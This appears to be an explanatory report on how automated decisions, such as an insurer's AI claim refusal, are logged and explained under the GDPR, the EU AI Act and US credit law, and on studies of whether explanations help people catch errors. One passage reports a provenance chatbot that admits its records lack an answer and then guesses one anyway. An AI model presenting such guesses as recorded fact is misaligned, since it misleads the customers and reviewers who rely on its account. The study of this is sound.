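Brandes also separates four properties that people often confuse. *Conformance* means the record passes automatic checks, such as a check that no required field is empty. *Adequacy* means the answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge. *Fidelity* means the record is true, which must be checked against evidence from outside the record. The *merits* concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record can describe a wrong decision, and a reviewer can use it to find the error.

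Whoever makes a decision should write the record of it at the time, because a reader can't distinguish an accurate account written later from a rationalization. The insurer's letter to the regulator should therefore separate facts in the original trace from those found in later tests.

### What European data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

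The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but the company argued that it had a trade secret to protect. It had told CK only that it gave certain data about her equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the assessment the operator used had found the opposite.

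An Austrian court asked how much the company had to disclose. The court's expert had recommended giving CK the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and other people's scores from a one-year period so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used. The company must provide it even if the calculation is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation. The company must also explain how it reached the unfavourable result,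 since that result did not match the score it had sent her.

A company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

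The judgment supports writing two explanations, one for the customer and one for the regulator. Sending the insurer's customer all six spans of the trace would not meet the requirement, but a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work. The refusal probably counts as a solely automated decision, since no person took part and it denied the customer money under a contract. Adding a human signature might not change that. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling in which the court treated a credit score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it.

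The refused claim also shows a limit of explaining a decision by varying personal data. The insurer could test whether a different start date or address would have changed the answer and truthfully report the results without mentioning the outdated document. An explanation of the procedure "actually applied" should mention that document.

### Logging and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main record-keeping duties to *high-risk* systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, and certain systems in regulated products. A *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, and a *deployer* uses it.

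| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically log events throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and include instructions on collecting and reading the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period |
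| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for the same minimum period, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain, on request, the system's role in certain harmful decisions and the main elements of the decision |

Article 12 requires logs for finding risks and monitoring the system, so a log can comply without containing a reason that a customer could use. Article 13 requires information for deployers. Only Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right. It covers most Annex III systems, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental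 rights.

Under Article 73, the provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. An engineer who deleted the outdated document the same afternoon might breach this rule if the system were high-risk and the incident serious. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect Article 73 reports from investigators with grey-box access to contain only a partial reconstruction and a probable cause.

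According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a 2026 change delayed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for systems in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. Articles 73 and 86 are in a different chapter from the other four, but both concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates.

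The amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the wording of Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 unchanged. But it lets the Commission limit some duties, including those on logging, for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. It also restates that the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This duty matters to firms that rent their models.

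Another guide to the changes, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says the official reason for the delay was that harmonized standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and had a draft in 2025. Following an international standard creates a legal presumption that a firm complies with the Act only once the EU has adopted a European version and published its reference in the Official Journal.

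The insurer's assistant probably falls outside these duties. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but doesn't mention claims on home policies. The customer would have to rely on the GDPR, her contract and insurance law.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law is older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an applicant to state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or scored too low is not specific enough.

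According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender could therefore write "length of employment" without saying how many years would have been enough. That reason is easier to read than a formula, but it may tell the applicant less than the comparison the European court suggested for CK.

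The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 that applied these duties to complex algorithms. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents, so a lender should check the status of any circular before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B rather than the circulars, and it applies even when a lender can't identify the reasons for a model's decision.

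### Whether explanations help people notice errors

All these laws are based on the assumption that people can use an explanation to recognize a bad decision. Experiments only partly support it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answer when it included an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

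Experts can be misled too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 American clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points when the model also highlighted parts of the X-ray as an explanation. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The difference between these two drops was not statistically significant, so the explanations did not reliably help clinicians notice the bias.

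Explanations can reduce overreliance on an AI when they save people enough of the effort of checking its answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found this in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Mazes are far simpler than insurance policies, and the experiments did not test whether people contest decisions about themselves.

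Looking up the cited source would not have helped the insurer's customer, because passage B does exclude burst pipes. The insurer could print beside each citation when the cited wording was in force and when her policy started. She could then notice the mismatch without knowing anything about the assistant.

### Answering follow-up questions from the trace

The person affected may have questions that a letter doesn't cover. In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that explains another AI system's results in conversation. Its software adds provenance records to a language model's prompt, including the data sources and how the explained system extracted information from them, and the language model writes the replies. Users can ask for more detail or a simpler account.

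In one example, a user asked how the system had defined the category "Oscar-winning actor", and the chatbot described the positive and negative examples it had learned from. The user then asked about an actor who had won an Oscar for something other than acting. The chatbot replied that the records didn't cover this, then suggested an answer anyway. An insurer would need to separate such guesses from recorded facts.

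Kalo and colleagues tested the chatbot with six kinds of simulated user and up to three exchanges per conversation. A language model scored the conversations from 1 to 5. Average scores for each kind of user were between 4.2 and 5.0 for correctness, but between 3.0 and 4.0 for depth and completeness. No people took part, so the scores do not show whether anyone understood the system better or could spot its errors.

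The insurer could offer something similar if each reply linked to the span it came from. If a customer asks "Did you look at my start date?", the reply should say only that the model received the date, because the trace doesn't show whether the model used it. The insurer should also save the conversation, since the customer may base a complaint on what the chatbot told her.

### Records that comply but explain nothing

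A customer may learn nothing about a decision even if the firm keeps logs, fills in every required field and sends a letter on time. Brandes found that his own earlier format accepted records that left blank all 19 fields for answering the ten questions. Stricter checks caught these records but could not catch vague or untrue answers. In another test, he altered a decision record to show reviewers as unanimous when they had disagreed, and the false version passed every check.

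Real records have similar problems. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and a public database collects these statements. Brandes examined 25 of them, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule, and a stricter reading raised this to 24. One had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. None included instructions for challenging the decision. The law requires those instructions in the notice sent to the user, which Brandes did not examine. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked them.

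Stricter requirements may also change what people write. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organization thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records.

A record can be valuable even if it explains nothing to the customer, because somebody else can use it to find the error. Brandes constructed a truthful record of a wrong decision about a clinical trial. The rule applied only to changes made after the trial had started, but the system had applied it to a change made before then. All the automatic checks passed, but a reader who compared the rule with the dates could see the mistake. The record also included where to send an objection.

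This reply works only if someone reads the records and has the power to act on them. Brandes did not test whether real readers could use sufficient records in this way, but a regulator could, by taking a random sample of the insurer's refusals, giving each record to a claims handler from another company, and asking her to decide the claim again. If she can't tell which policy wording applied, the record is inadequate, even if every field is filled in.
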